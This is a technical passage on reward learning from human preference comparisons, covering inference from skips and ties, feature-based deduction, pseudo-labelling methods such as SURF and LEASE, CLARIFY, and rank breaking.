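These rules are special cases of a simple count. Imagine walking from one segment to another through the person's responses, always going from winner to loser at a choice but in either direction at a skip. Each choice takes us down by more than d, and each skip takes us up by at most d. If a walk from x to z uses k choices and s skips, with at least one choice, then

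$$u(x) - u(z) > (k - s)\,d$$

If there are at least as many choices as skips, x is better than z. If there are more choices than skips, the person would also choose x over z. The order of the steps makes no difference.

A standard shortest-path algorithm can find the best walk between every pair of segments. For 100 segments this takes about a million steps, which is trivial for a computer. The algorithm doesn't need the value of d, because only the number of choices and skips matters. It finds every comparison that follows from the responses under this model, because each one follows from a walk of this type.

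For example, suppose segments A, B, C and D have values of 10, 7, 5.5 and 3, and d is 2. The person chooses A over B, skips B and C, and chooses C over D. The table shows what can be deduced about all six pairs.

| Pair | True difference | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | Asked | The person chooses A |
| B and C | 1.5 | Asked | Skip, order unknown |
| C and D | 2.5 | Asked | The person chooses C |
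| A and C | 4.5 | One choice, one skip | A is better |
| B and D | 4 | One skip, one choice | B is better |
| A and D | 7 | Two choices, one skip | The person would choose A |

The system infers three more comparisons from two choices and one skip, and one pair remains open. If it had discarded the skip, it would have inferred nothing, because no chain of arrows connects A and B with C and D.

The result for A and C is weaker than the result for A and D. If C were worth 8.9 instead of 5.5, the person would have given the same three responses, but A would be only 1.1 better than C, so they would skip that pair if asked. The inferred label is still correct about which segment is better, but it does not predict the person's response.

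A fifth segment could settle the order of B and C. If segment E is worth 8, the person would choose E over C but skip the query comparing E and B. This gives a walk from B to C with one skip and one choice, so B must be better than C. A system can therefore detect a difference too small for the person to notice. Any segment worth more than 7.5 and at most 9, or at least 3.5 and less than 5, would work. If segments are spread evenly between 0 and 100, a random one has a 3% chance of falling in one of these ranges, so this is an inefficient way to settle one pair.

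The rules help more when a skip interrupts a long chain. For example, if six segments are worth 20, 17, 14, 13, 10 and 7, and d is again 2, a person asked about each neighbouring pair makes two choices, skips once and makes two more choices. Ordinary transitivity gives two separate chains of three segments, with three labelled pairs each. The skip connects the chains and adds eight more pairs, so the system can order 14 of the 15 possible pairs, all except the skipped one, instead of six.

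LiRE's tie groups also give most of these pairs, and they are reliable when a walk includes one tie and at least one choice. With two ties and one choice, they can rank the worse segment higher. Suppose P, Q, R and S are worth 3, 4.5, 6 and 3.5, and the threshold is still 2. The person ties P with Q, ties Q with R, and chooses R over S. Putting P, Q and R in the same group implies that P is better than S, although S is better. The count is one choice and two skips, which correctly gives no inference about P and S.

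### When the threshold varies

Luce allows the threshold, or smallest noticeable difference, to depend on how good the options are. A person might notice a small improvement in a clumsy walk but need a bigger one to tell two good walks apart. The deductions still hold as long as the value needed to beat a segment rises with that segment's value. They can fail if responses from people with different thresholds are combined. Suppose x, y and z are worth 5, 3 and 6. A person with a threshold of 1 chooses x over y, and a person with a threshold of 4 skips the query comparing y and z. Combining these responses would wrongly put x above z.

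A similar problem arises when some segments are harder to judge than others. Suppose segments A and B are clear, with A worth 10 to 11 and B worth 7 to 8, but segment C is blurry, and the person can only tell that it is worth between 5 and 20. The person chooses A over B, then skips the comparison between B and C. The first rule would rank A above C, even though C could be worth 15.

The second rule still works here. If the person also chooses the blurry clip over a fourth clip, the fourth must be worth less than 5, because the person was sure of the choice. The better clear clip therefore beats the fourth. In general, a choice, a skip and another choice, in that order, give a valid comparison if the person chooses only when certain. When the person skips because they cannot tell, the second rule is the only one of the three a system can safely use, and showing a clearer clip is usually better.

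The rules also assume that people always respond in the same way to the same difference, so random errors can lead to wrong conclusions. For example, in the "About Equal" model with δ equal to 1, if x and y are equally good and z is better by 1, the person chooses x over y with probability 0.27 and calls y and z about equal with probability 0.38. Both happen about 10% of the time, and the first rule then leads to the wrong conclusion that x is better than z. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues avoid this problem by updating the probability of each possible reward function after each response, instead of treating any response as certain.

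### Skips between segments that cannot be traded off

If a person skips because each segment has a different advantage, the rules can give wrong comparisons even when every response is correct. For example, a person might score walks on speed and steadiness, and choose one only if it is better on both.

| Walk | Speed | Steadiness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 9 |
| D | 1 | 8 |

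The person chooses A over B, skips the query comparing B and C, and chooses C over D. If the skip meant that B and C were too alike, the person would have to choose A over D. But they would skip that pair too, because A is much faster and D is much steadier.

If a person prefers A to B but skips the query comparing B with C, we can sometimes rule out an order between A and C. When the person's choices are transitive, C can't be better than A, because C would then also be better than B and the person would not have skipped. We still can't infer a new order, because the person may either prefer A to C or be unable to compare them.

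A system can sometimes detect from the pattern of responses that a person skipped a query for a reason other than similarity. If the person chooses x over y and y over z, the values of x and z must differ by more than 2d, so no segment can be within d of both. If the person then skips w against both x and z, at least one of those skips must have a reason other than similarity. For example, walks with speed and steadiness scores of (9, 3), (8, 2) and (7, 1) form such a chain, and the person would skip a walk with scores of (1, 9) against all three. A system that detects this pattern should stop using those skips for deductions.

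Designers can also reduce these skips by showing pairs that differ in only a few features. A person who only has to judge whether one walk is faster has less to trade off. In a small pilot study, Basu and colleagues found that people's comparisons were more consistent when the system also asked about features. They suggest this may be because the system selected pairs with few differences. Their estimates imply that when two trajectories differed in reward by half a unit, people picked the better one about 94% of the time, compared with 69% when the system asked only for comparisons.

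### Skips between segments that are both poor

When both segments are poor, a skip gives information about segments the person has never seen together. In *B-Pref*, a teacher without noise skips only if both segments are worth less than the threshold. If it answers, at least one segment must have reached the threshold, and the winner is the better of the two, so the winner reached it. Let t be the threshold when the teacher chose x over y, and let s be the threshold when it skipped p and q. If t is at least as high as s, then

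$$u(x) \ge t \ge s > \max\left(u(p), u(q)\right)$$

The past winner is therefore better than both skipped segments.

For example, suppose the threshold is 6. The teacher sees segments worth 8 and 3 and chooses the one worth 8. It then skips segments worth 4 and 5. The segment worth 8 must be better than both skipped ones, which gives two inferred pairs. We can't infer which skipped segment is better, or how the losing segment compares with either of them, since it could have been worth anything up to 8.

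The condition on the thresholds matters because, in *B-Pref*, the threshold rises as the agent improves. Suppose the threshold is 2 early in training, and a segment worth 3 wins a comparison. Later, when the threshold has risen to 6, the teacher skips a query comparing segments worth 4 and 5. The early winner is worse than both, so inferring that it is better would give two wrong labels. A later winner is better than any segment from an earlier skip, as long as the agent's performance, and therefore the threshold, has not fallen since that skip.

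The system does not know a real person's threshold. The person's standards may rise as they see better behaviour, or fall when they get tired of skipping. They may also be inconsistent about when to skip. For example, they might choose the less bad of two segments worth 2 and 1, then skip segments worth 4 and 5 a minute later. The deduction would again put a worse segment above two better ones. To avoid this, the system could ask the person whether each winner is acceptable and use only those that are.

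Because every eligible winner beats every skipped segment, the number of inferred pairs grows quickly. If the person makes 80 choices and skips 20 pairs, all with different segments, and the threshold stays fixed, the 80 winners and 40 skipped segments give 80 × 40 = 3,200 inferred pairs. But these labels only separate segments that reached the threshold from segments that did not, much like comparing every segment with one fixed segment.

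The value of this separation depends on the threshold. At a tenth of the agent's average, as in *B-Pref*, the skipped segments earn very little reward, and the reward model may already score them low. The inferred pairs are probably most useful early in training, when the model has been trained on few comparisons. A person with a higher threshold would provide more useful labels but also skip more often.

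### Recording the reason

Misinterpreting why a person skipped a query can do serious harm. Suppose a person skips two excellent clips, worth 9 and 8.5, because they look the same. If the system treats both as poor, it will rank every past winner above them, including one worth only 7. Training would then lower the scores of some of the agent's best behaviour. This is most likely late in training, when the agent performs well and its clips look more alike.

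The opposite mistake is less harmful. Suppose a noiseless *B-Pref* teacher with a fixed threshold of 6 skips segments worth 5 and 0.5, and the system assumes the teacher skipped them because they were too alike. If the teacher has chosen a third segment over one of them, the first rule ranks the third segment above both. This is correct, because any segment this teacher chooses must be worth at least 6. The system goes wrong only if it also labels the skipped pair as a tie, which would train the reward model to rate the two segments equally.

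An interface should therefore ask why the person skipped. One extra click is enough, with options such as "too similar", "both bad", "good in different ways" and "can't tell". There should also be an option for people who have more than one reason or don't know their reason, and the system should infer nothing from skips marked that way.

The system should also record who skipped and when, because different people have different thresholds and a person's standard for what counts as bad can change during training. If the reason for the skip is "can't tell", the system should keep the pair and ask again with a longer clip or a better camera angle. If the reason is "good in different ways", it could ask which difference matters more, since the reward model lacks that information.

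## Predicting unasked pairs from features or a trained model

The preference graph and the threshold rules use only the responses people gave, so they can't rank a segment that nobody has judged. A system that also uses the segments' content can compare two new segments. The comparison is exact if the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Otherwise, a trained reward model can estimate the answer.

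### When reward is a weighted sum of features

Suppose every segment x has a list of known features φ(x), such as speed and steadiness, and its reward is r(x) = w · φ(x), where the weights w are unknown. If the person correctly chooses A over B, then

$$w \cdot \left(\phi(A) - \phi(B)\right) > 0$$

This rules out all weights that would make B at least as good as A. Write v₁, v₂ and so on for the feature differences of the answered pairs, always winner minus loser. A new pair, E and F, follows from the answers if we can build its difference out of the old ones without using a negative multiple:

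$$\phi(E) - \phi(F) = \sum_i c_i v_i, \quad c_i \ge 0$$

At least one multiple must be above zero. Each term on the right then adds zero or positive reward, so E is better than F. If no such combination exists in either direction, some weights that fit every answer rank E above F and others rank F above E, so the answers don't determine which is better. A standard linear-programming solver can check whether such a combination exists.

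Transitivity is the special case in which we add two differences. If the person chooses A over B and B over C, then φ(A) − φ(C) is the sum of φ(A) − φ(B) and φ(B) − φ(C), because φ(B) cancels. Features also allow inferences between pairs that share no segment, as in this example with eight different walks.

| Pair | Difference in speed | Difference in steadiness | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
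| A and B | 2 | −1 | Asked | The person chooses A |
| C and D | −1 | 3 | Asked | The person chooses C |
| E and F | 1 | 2 | Sum of the first two rows | E is better |
| G and H | 3 | −2 | No valid combination | Open |

The first answer shows that two units of speed are worth more than one unit of steadiness, and the second shows that three units of steadiness are worth more than one unit of speed. A unit of steadiness is therefore worth between a third of a unit and two units of speed. G beats H only if a unit of steadiness is worth less than one and a half units of speed, so the two answers don't determine which of G and H is preferred. The system doesn't need to be told that speed is good, because 0.6 times the first difference plus 0.2 times the second gives one unit of speed and no change in steadiness.

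These two answers settle three quarters of all pairs whose differences point in random directions. The preference graph would infer nothing from them.

Skips can help here too, if the person skips only when the difference in reward is within their discrimination threshold. Suppose they skip a pair that differs by 1 in speed and −1 in steadiness. G and H differ by the sum of this skipped difference and the first answered one. The answered pair differs in reward by more than the threshold, and the skipped pair lowers the total by at most the threshold, so G must be better than H. As with the other deductions from skips, nobody seems to have tested this in reward learning.

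The predictions are reliable only if the features cover what the user cares about. If walk E scratches the floor and no feature measures floor damage, the system will still rank E above F.

### Asking only what is still open

*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) presents a ranking algorithm based on this kind of inference. Each object has a known position in an m-dimensional space, and the person prefers whichever object is closer to their unknown ideal point in that space. A reward that is a weighted sum of features is a special case of this model.

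The points equally far from two objects form a boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. Each comparison shows which side of its boundary the ideal point is on, so the answers so far confine the ideal point to a region. The algorithm takes the objects in random order and goes through each new object's comparisons with the earlier ones. It queries the person only if the pair's boundary crosses the region. Otherwise only one answer is possible, and the algorithm fills it in.

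To rank n objects, it needs on average

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{questions}] \le \lceil 2ma \rceil \log_2 n$$

where a is a constant. The logarithm appears because the region shrinks quickly. Once k objects are in order, a comparison with the next one is still open with probability of at most 2ma/k². There are k such comparisons, so the new object requires at most 2ma/k questions on average, and the sum of 1/k grows like a logarithm.

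The bound assumes that the positions are known and in no special alignment, that every answer agrees with the person's true ranking, and that all rankings the geometry allows are equally likely. If some rankings are more likely than others, the bound rises by at most a constant factor, provided none is far more likely than average. In two or more dimensions, an unlucky arrangement can require n − 1 questions. If the pairs are chosen at random, the person has to compare almost every pair before the ranking is certain.

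Under this model, a hundred objects in a plane have only about 12 million possible rankings, so the minimum is about 24 answers, compared with 525 when nothing is known about the objects. In simulations with 100 objects and between 1 and 100 dimensions, the algorithm never needed more than twice the minimum. At twice the minimum, 48 answers would label all 4,950 pairs in the plane, or about a hundred pairs per answer, compared with 8.6 for LiRE's ranked list of 100 segments.

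People sometimes answer wrongly. If their mistakes are independent, the algorithm can repeat each question and take a majority vote. But one person may give the same wrong answer every time, so Jamieson and Nowak also give a version that compares A with B through objects likely to rank between them. It asks about A and K, then K and B, for several such objects K, and counts how many of these pairs of answers place A above B and how many place B above A.

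They tested this version on human judgements of how similar 100 sounds are. With the sounds placed in two dimensions, it queried 14.5% of the pairs and got 31% of all pairs wrong, measured against the human judgements. The positions were computed from all the similarity judgements, but the distances between them still got 23% wrong. Most of the error therefore came from describing each sound with two numbers, which better questions could not have fixed.

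### Labels from a trained model

For most robot tasks and nearly all text, nobody has a list of features whose weighted sum gives the reward. A neural network learns its own features from the comparisons, and its predictions can then label pairs that nobody has judged. These labels, called pseudo-labels, were already common in image recognition when *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) applied them to preference-based reinforcement learning.

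SURF draws ten times as many unlabelled pairs as labelled ones from the agent's stored experience. The reward model predicts the winner of each unlabelled pair, and the system keeps the prediction only if its probability exceeds 0.99, or 0.999 on some tasks. In the Bradley–Terry model, these thresholds require reward gaps of 4.6 and 6.9. The reward model trains on the kept predictions as ordinary strict labels, together with the human answers. SURF predicts the labels again at every training step, so a pair can gain or lose its label as the model changes.

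SURF also cuts each clip in a pair to a shorter one that starts at a random point, and assumes the person's preference stays the same. Both shortened clips must have the same length, because the model adds up reward over time and a longer clip would have an advantage.

A kept pseudo-label has little effect when the model trains on the same two clips. At a confidence of 0.99, its gradient with respect to the gap between the clips' predicted scores has a size of 0.01, compared with 0.5 for a human answer on a pair the model rates as even. Pseudo-labels can still matter because there are so many of them. Shortening the clips may also make each label more informative by reducing the gap, although Park and colleagues found that pseudo-labels helped on a simulated walking task even without shortening.

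With 400 answers from a simulated teacher, SURF trained a robot arm to open a window as well as an agent trained on the true reward did. PEBBLE, the method it extends, needed 2,500. SURF's advantage was largest when it had the fewest answers to learn from. Lowering the confidence threshold to 0.95 made the results worse.

Two years later, *LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to learning from a fixed set of recordings, where the agent cannot try anything new. LEASE trains a second network to predict what happens after each action, and uses it to generate new trajectories for the reward model to label. It keeps a label only if the average confidence of three reward models is above 0.85 or 0.95, depending on the task, and their predictions differ little.

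Each row of the table shows the average score over six tasks, on a scale where a random agent scores 0 and an expert scores 100. CQL and IQL are algorithms for training an agent on recorded data. The locomotion labels came from people and the robot-hand labels from the true reward.

| Tasks and algorithm | 100 labels | 100 labels with LEASE | 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, CQL | 59.4 | 64.4 | 64.5 |
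| Locomotion, IQL | 65.2 | 66.4 | 77.9 |
| Robot hand, CQL | 59.4 | 61.5 | 63.0 |
| Robot hand, IQL | 67.1 | 71.3 | 70.1 |

In three of the four rows, LEASE came close to the result obtained with twenty times as many labels, but in the second row it closed less than a tenth of the gap. The first row is also weaker evidence than it looks, because one task with widely varying results accounts for 3.5 of the 5 points gained.

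When Liu, Li and colleagues kept every generated label, without the filter, the reward model was less accurate than one trained on the 100 human labels alone. In their error bound for the reward model, one term shrinks as the number of labels grows, while another rises with the share of generated labels that are wrong.

He, Wang and colleagues (2024) used pseudo-labels for text in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*. They trained a language model on a small set of labelled comparisons and had it label the rest. They kept the labels with a confidence of at least 0.8, trained the model again and repeated the process, usually for three rounds. Each round relabelled the whole collection, so labels from earlier rounds could be changed or dropped.

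They measured accuracy on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. Self-training raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which started with a sixteenth of the labels, from 68.8% to 84.2%. Training on all the labels gave 86.2%, so self-training closed almost nine tenths of the gap. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma started with a quarter of the labels and rose from 52.4% to 62.5%, compared with 65.8% when trained on all of them. Both models are small by today's standards.

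### Confident mistakes

A pseudo-label always matches the prediction of the model that produced it. If the model ranks a pair the wrong way round, training on that label makes the model more confident in the wrong ranking. The next round of labelling then accepts more pairs of the same kind.

A human answer would quickly correct a confident but wrong pseudo-label. At a confidence of 0.99, a contradicting answer produces a gradient 99 times as large as the pseudo-label's. But active querying usually asks about pairs on which the models are uncertain or disagree, so the pairs that every model gets confidently wrong are among the least likely to be asked about, even though they most need a human answer.

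Filtering pseudo-labels by confidence is safe if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. On three robot-hand tasks, LEASE's filter used a confidence threshold of 0.95 but raised pseudo-label accuracy only from 85.4% to 87.4%, so about one label in eight was still wrong. Self-training can improve the match between confidence and accuracy. He and colleagues found that Gemma's stated confidence was too low at first but matched its accuracy better after three rounds. They warn, however, that a model trained on very few labels may produce poor pseudo-labels and spread its errors.

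He et al. further trained PairRM, a small, ready-made reward model, using only its own labels. Its accuracy on safety questions rose from 39.8% to 88.9%, but on a set of difficult chat questions that tends to favour simpler answers, it fell from 53.3% to 43.0%, which is worse than guessing. This drop looks like the model strengthening its own bias, since a model that favours long answers will confidently label the longer answer as better and then learn from that label. He et al. give a different but compatible explanation for such drops, which they also saw in Gemma. They attribute them to a conflict between this set and the easier chat questions, which favour longer answers.

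Errors are also likely where a small detail decides the preference. *STRAPPER* (Kang, He et al., 2023) describes two driving clips that are almost identical, except that in one the car fails to avoid a pedestrian. A person ranks a third clip, of clumsy but safe driving, between the two. A model trained to treat similar clips alike will tend to miss this ordering. Shortening the clips, as SURF does, could also cut out the dangerous moment and make the label wrong for what remains.

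Kang and colleagues point out that self-training makes the problem worse. Early in training, the model is likely to predict a tie between the two similar clips, and the next model learns from that tie to ignore the difference. To counter this, they add a term to the loss that penalises the model when its prediction for one pair matches the label of another pair drawn at random. This discourages vague predictions that would suit any pair, but it gives the model no new information about pedestrians.

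### Learning when to ask a person

A system can train a second model to decide which predictions to accept, instead of relying on the first model's own confidence. *Predictive Sampling for Efficient Pairwise Subjective Image Quality Assessment* (Mohammadi and Ascenso, 2023) does this for tests in which people compare damaged or compressed versions of a photograph. Fifteen versions make 105 pairs, but a test should last no more than half an hour because tired people start to answer at random.

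The system first calculates seven standard quality measures for each version relative to the original photograph. A classifier uses both versions' measures to determine whether to predict the answer or ask people. For pairs to be predicted, another model estimates the probability that people would prefer each version. A Bradley–Terry model then calculates the quality scores from a single table of predicted and human answers.

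Both models learn from earlier tests in which people compared the images. The classifier can therefore learn where predictions tend to fail, including cases where the predictor would be confident. Mohammadi and Ascenso report better results than other ways of choosing pairs, for the same number of human comparisons. The system makes all its decisions before the test begins, so any number of people can answer at once.

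The scheme relies on good measures and plenty of past comparisons of similar material, which are available in image testing but not when a robot starts learning a new task. As the robot improves, its behaviour also becomes less like the behaviour people judged earlier.

### Using skips to choose clearer questions

A system can also learn from a skip without labelling any pair. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses skips to learn which segments people find hard to tell apart, and then avoids asking about such pairs.

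CLARIFY trains a network that turns each segment into a point in an abstract space, called an embedding. One part of the training loss uses only whether the person answered:

$$L_{\text{amb}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{answered}}\left[\ell(z_0, z_1)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{skipped}}\left[\ell(z_0, z_1)\right]$$

Here z₀ and z₁ are the points for the two segments, and ℓ is the distance between them. Training pushes the segments in answered pairs apart and pulls those in skipped pairs together. This training alone can map all the skipped segments to one point, and it doesn't use information about which segment won.

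Another part of the loss compares two answered pairs at a time. If z⁺ beat z⁻ in one pair and y⁺ beat y⁻ in the other, training minimises

$$L_{\text{quad}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(z^+, y^+) + \ell(z^-, y^-) - \ell(z^+, y^-) - \ell(y^+, z^-)\right]$$

This draws winners towards winners and losers towards losers. Suppose the points lie on a line at their true values, with winners at 8 and 7 and their losers at 3 and 2. The distances within the two groups add up to 2, and the distances from each winner to the other pair's loser add up to 10. The loss rewards the first sum being smaller than the second. If one pair is 9 over 8 and the other is 3 over 2, both sums are 12, so the loss doesn't penalize a good segment for losing to a better one. A hundred answers also give 4,950 pairs of answers to train on. Two further terms keep the points near a fixed scale and make each point hold enough detail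 to reconstruct the agent's actions.

CLARIFY uses past pairs to estimate how often people answered at each distance in the embedding. It then samples candidate pairs, favouring distances at which people usually answered, and selects as new questions those on which its reward models disagree most. Taking only the distances with the highest answer rates reduced success at turning a dial from 77.5% to 61.3%, probably because the questions became too similar to one another.

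Mu and colleagues tested the method with a simulated teacher who skipped a pair when the two segments' rewards differed by less than a fraction ε of the average segment reward. They call ε the skip rate, but it is a threshold on the reward difference, so the share of pairs skipped can be quite different from ε. The table compares the method's success rates, in percent, on five robot-arm tasks with those of the best of five other methods, one of which was LiRE.

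| Task | CLARIFY, ε = 0.5 | Best other, ε = 0.5 | CLARIFY, ε = 0.7 | Best other, ε = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a dial | 77.5 | 57.3 | 79.4 | 63.4 |
| Sweep an object into a goal | 68.0 | 61.0 | 59.7 | 56.0 |
| Use a hammer | 26.8 | 16.2 | 28.8 | 14.3 |
| Close a box | 29.4 | 8.3 | 17.5 | 7.7 |
| Insert a peg | 24.3 | 22.0 | 23.0 | 23.8 |

CLARIFY had the best average result on all nine tasks at 0.5 and on eight of them at 0.7, though some margins were small compared with the variation between runs. The teacher gave a clear answer to 76% of CLARIFY's questions about the dial and to 32% of those from OPRL, which asks wherever its reward models disagree most.

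People also answered CLARIFY's questions more often than OPRL's. In a test with a simulated walker, with 100 responses in each of three runs, they stated a preference for 63% of CLARIFY's questions and 53% of OPRL's. Their preferences matched the true reward 87% of the time with CLARIFY and 67% with OPRL, and the agents trained on these answers scored 421 with CLARIFY and 266 with OPRL. This is a small test on one task, but the gap in accuracy suggests that difficult questions produce wrong answers as well as skips. In a separate test, people answered more often and more accurately as the true difference in reward grew, which supports treating many skips as a sign of similarity.

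CLARIFY pulls the two segments of every skipped pair together in its embedding, even when they are very different. For example, a person might skip a comparison between a fast, reckless walk and a slow, steady one because they can't weigh speed against safety. The damage is limited, because the embedding only affects which questions the system asks, and the reward model learns from answered pairs alone.

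### Training directly on ties

The reward model can learn from a person's answer that two segments are equally good. *Multi-Type Preference Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) penalizes the squared difference between the rewards of tied segments. Its method, MTPL, adds this penalty, usually multiplied by 0.05, to the ordinary loss on answers that prefer one segment.

The usual cross-entropy loss, with a label of one half for ties, also pulls the two rewards together. Its gradient with respect to the reward gap never exceeds 0.5, whereas the squared penalty's gradient keeps growing with the gap. At a weight of 0.05, the squared penalty pulls harder only when the gap is larger than about 5.

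Liu, Xu and colleagues added their penalty to four existing methods, including SeqRank, and tested each on ten simulated tasks with 200 to 1,000 responses from a simulated teacher. Average reward rose by 27% across eight of the tasks. They report the other two separately because the increases were so large (40,490% and 3,188%), mostly because the starting scores were close to zero. On the first of these, steering a ball to a target, PEBBLE's score rose from 1.25 to 677, compared with 897 for an agent trained on the true reward. Fewer than 5% of the teacher's responses on that task were strict preferences, so a method that learns little from ties had almost nothing to learn from.

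The other approach is to include ties in the probability model, as the "About Equal" model does. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) uses the same model in a notation from 1967, which replaces the minimum perceivable difference δ with θ = e^δ. Ties become more common as θ rises above 1.

Liu, Ge and Zhu show that an ordinary Bradley–Terry model underestimates the strength of a preference if the interface doesn't offer ties and people choose at random when two answers seem equal. Suppose θ is 5 and A's reward is higher than B's by 2. If people could declare a tie, they would choose A 60% of the time, B 3% and a tie 38%. Without that option, they choose A 79% of the time, and the model still ranks A above B but estimates the difference in reward as only 1.3.

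Researchers can correct this error even in data without ties by choosing a value for θ and working backwards from the estimated gap to the true one. The correction raised a very small language model's accuracy at predicting human choices from 53% to 60%. When it was applied to a larger model, two AI judges preferred the model's answers to those from ordinary training in 56% and 54% of the cases where they picked a winner.

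Because they had no human data with ties, Liu, Ge and Zhu used two language models to mark the ties in a set of more than 160,000 comparisons. One model marked 847 ties and the other 3,553, and nobody asked people which was right. Training with the tie formula helped more when tied pairs made up a larger share of the data.

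## Training a reward model on inferred comparisons

When a person prefers segment A to B and B to C, SeqRank and LiRE add a third pair to the training data, labelling A as better than C. It isn't obvious why this should help, because a reward model gives each segment a single number, so a model that ranks A above B and B above C already ranks A above C.

If the deduction is sound, the inferred third label adds no information, because any rewards that fit the two answers also fit that label. This is true whether the rewards come from a weighted sum of features or from a neural network. Any benefit must come from how the extra pair changes training.

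### How extra pairs change training

An untrained model gives either choice a probability of about one half, so each label at first pushes the winner's score up and the loser's score down with a gradient of about one half. Suppose a person has ranked ten segments, and the model trains only on the nine pairs of neighbours. Each of the eight middle segments wins one comparison and loses one, so its two gradients cancel, and the first training step changes only the scores of the best and worst segments.

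With all 45 pairs, the kth segment from the bottom wins k − 1 comparisons and loses 10 − k, which gives a total force of

$$\frac{(k-1)-(10-k)}{2} = k - 5.5$$

The forces rise in equal steps from −4.5 for the worst segment to 4.5 for the best. One training step now puts all ten segments in the right order, and the gap between the best and the worst grows nine times as fast (1.8 times if the loss is an average over pairs instead of a sum). The change is smaller for LiRE, because the 24 answers it needs to sort ten segments already include some pairs that are far apart in the list.

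A neural network can't change each score separately, but the forces cancel in the same way. If it trains only on comparisons between neighbours, its first training step depends only on the best and worst segments, whereas with all the pairs it depends on all ten.

Inference also changes how often each segment appears in training. In the ten-segment example of SeqRank's root version, the best segment arrives last, so it appears in only one of the nine queried pairs. After inference, it appears in nine of the 26 pairs. The second and third best also appear in nine pairs each, and no other segment appears in more than five. Much of the training is therefore spent on distinguishing the best segments from the rest.

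If no answers conflict, the rewards never converge, because the model can always lower the loss by widening the reward gap in every pair. The learned rewards therefore depend on when training stops and on any limits on the network's output. Choi and colleagues trained most of their reward models for 300 passes through the labelled pairs, but also tried 5,000. The table shows average success rates over eight robot-arm tasks, with 500 answers and the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

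| Training | Unrelated pairs | LiRE |
|---|---|---|
| 300 passes | 40.4% | 45.9% |
| 5,000 passes | 56.7% | 74.6% |

LiRE has about eleven times as many pairs, so each pass probably contains more training steps. Some of its advantage at 300 passes may come from those extra steps, since unrelated pairs also did better with longer training. But LiRE's lead grew from 5.5 points to 18 with longer training, so extra steps can't be the whole explanation. LiRE also uses different queries, comparing each segment with several others, and these results don't separate the effects of the queries and the inferred labels.

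Choi and colleagues attribute LiRE's advantage to the strength of preference that a ranked list implies, which they call "second-order" preference. They argue that a reward model can't learn this from unrelated pairs, because each segment appears in only one comparison. When they plotted estimated rewards against true ones for a box-closing task, LiRE's estimates agreed more closely with the true rewards.

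The claim is weaker than it sounds, because if a list runs A, B, C from worst to best, any rewards that fit this order also make C's lead over A larger than its lead over B. The asked pairs alone would therefore be enough. The list doesn't show whether B is closer to A or to C, but response times can help with that. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues explain that this matters because an agent choosing between a safe, mediocre action and one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic needs to know how much better or worse each outcome is.

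### Counting the same answer twice

In the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a chain. If the person chooses A over B with probability 0.75, the odds are 3 to 1 and the reward gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. If the same is true of B and C, the odds for A over C are 9 to 1, and

$$P(A \succ C) = \frac{0.75 \times 0.75}{0.75 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.25} = 0.9$$

A person asked to compare A and C would still choose C one time in ten, but the inferred label is 1, as if A were certain to win.

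Asked pairs also get a label of 1, even when the person had only a 75% chance of giving that answer. This causes no error on average, because in a large set of such pairs a quarter of the answers go the other way. The same can be true of inferred labels. If the person answers the two questions independently, both answers favour the better segment 56.25% of the time and both favour the worse one 6.25%. In the remaining cases the answers don't form a chain, so the system infers nothing. Nine in ten inferred labels therefore put A above C, the same share that direct answers about A and C would give.

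The harm comes from treating the inferred label as new evidence. Suppose each reward has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the person chooses A over B and B over C. The most probable rewards are then 0.40, 0 and −0.40, which give A a 69% chance of being chosen over C. If the system adds the inferred pair as though the person had answered it, the rewards become 0.59, 0 and −0.59, and the chance rises to 77%, even though the person has given no new information.

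If the Bradley–Terry model is right, training on only the asked pairs already weights all of the person's answers correctly. Adding inferred labels can still speed up training, but it makes the reward model's probabilities less trustworthy.

### Splitting a ranking into pairs

Statisticians have studied a close relative of this problem, in which each person ranks several items at once. Their usual starting point is the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the person picks the best item, then the best of those left, and so on. For three items,

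$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}+e^{r(C)}} \times \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(B)}+e^{r(C)}}$$

With the odds from the example above, e^r is 9 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C, so the probability of this ranking is 9/13 × 3/4, or about 0.52.

Rank breaking means splitting each ranking into pairs and fitting the Bradley–Terry model to them as if they were independent. The pairs aren't independent, because a ranking never contains a cycle, while three independent answers in the example would form one 11% of the time. The fitted rewards can still be right, depending on which pairs the system keeps. In the table, many people rank A, B and C according to the Plackett–Luce model, and the true chance of preferring A to C is 90%.

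| Pairs the system keeps | Share of A–C pairs that A wins |
|---|---|
| All pairs from the full ranking | 90% |
| Only neighbours in the ranking | 82.5% |
| The best item over each of the others | 90% |
| Each of the others over the worst item | 94.5% |

Keeping only pairs of neighbours in each ranking makes A look weaker than it is. When B ranks between A and C, the system drops the A–C pair, which A wins in 27 of every 28 such rankings.

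Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, proved that estimates from all pairs in full rankings are consistent, meaning they approach the true values as the number of rankings grows. Estimates from only neighbouring pairs in each ranking are inconsistent unless all the items are equally good. In simulations with ten items, using all pairs was about as accurate as the standard method of fitting whole rankings and took less computing time. On real rankings of ten kinds of sushi, the standard method did better, probably because the Plackett–Luce model describes those preferences poorly.

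Khetan and Oh (2016) point out in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* that when people give only part of a ranking, weighting every available pair equally can leave some error even with unlimited data. The remedy is to find separators, which are items whose position relative to every other item is known. The system compares each separator with every item below it and gives all those comparisons the same weight.

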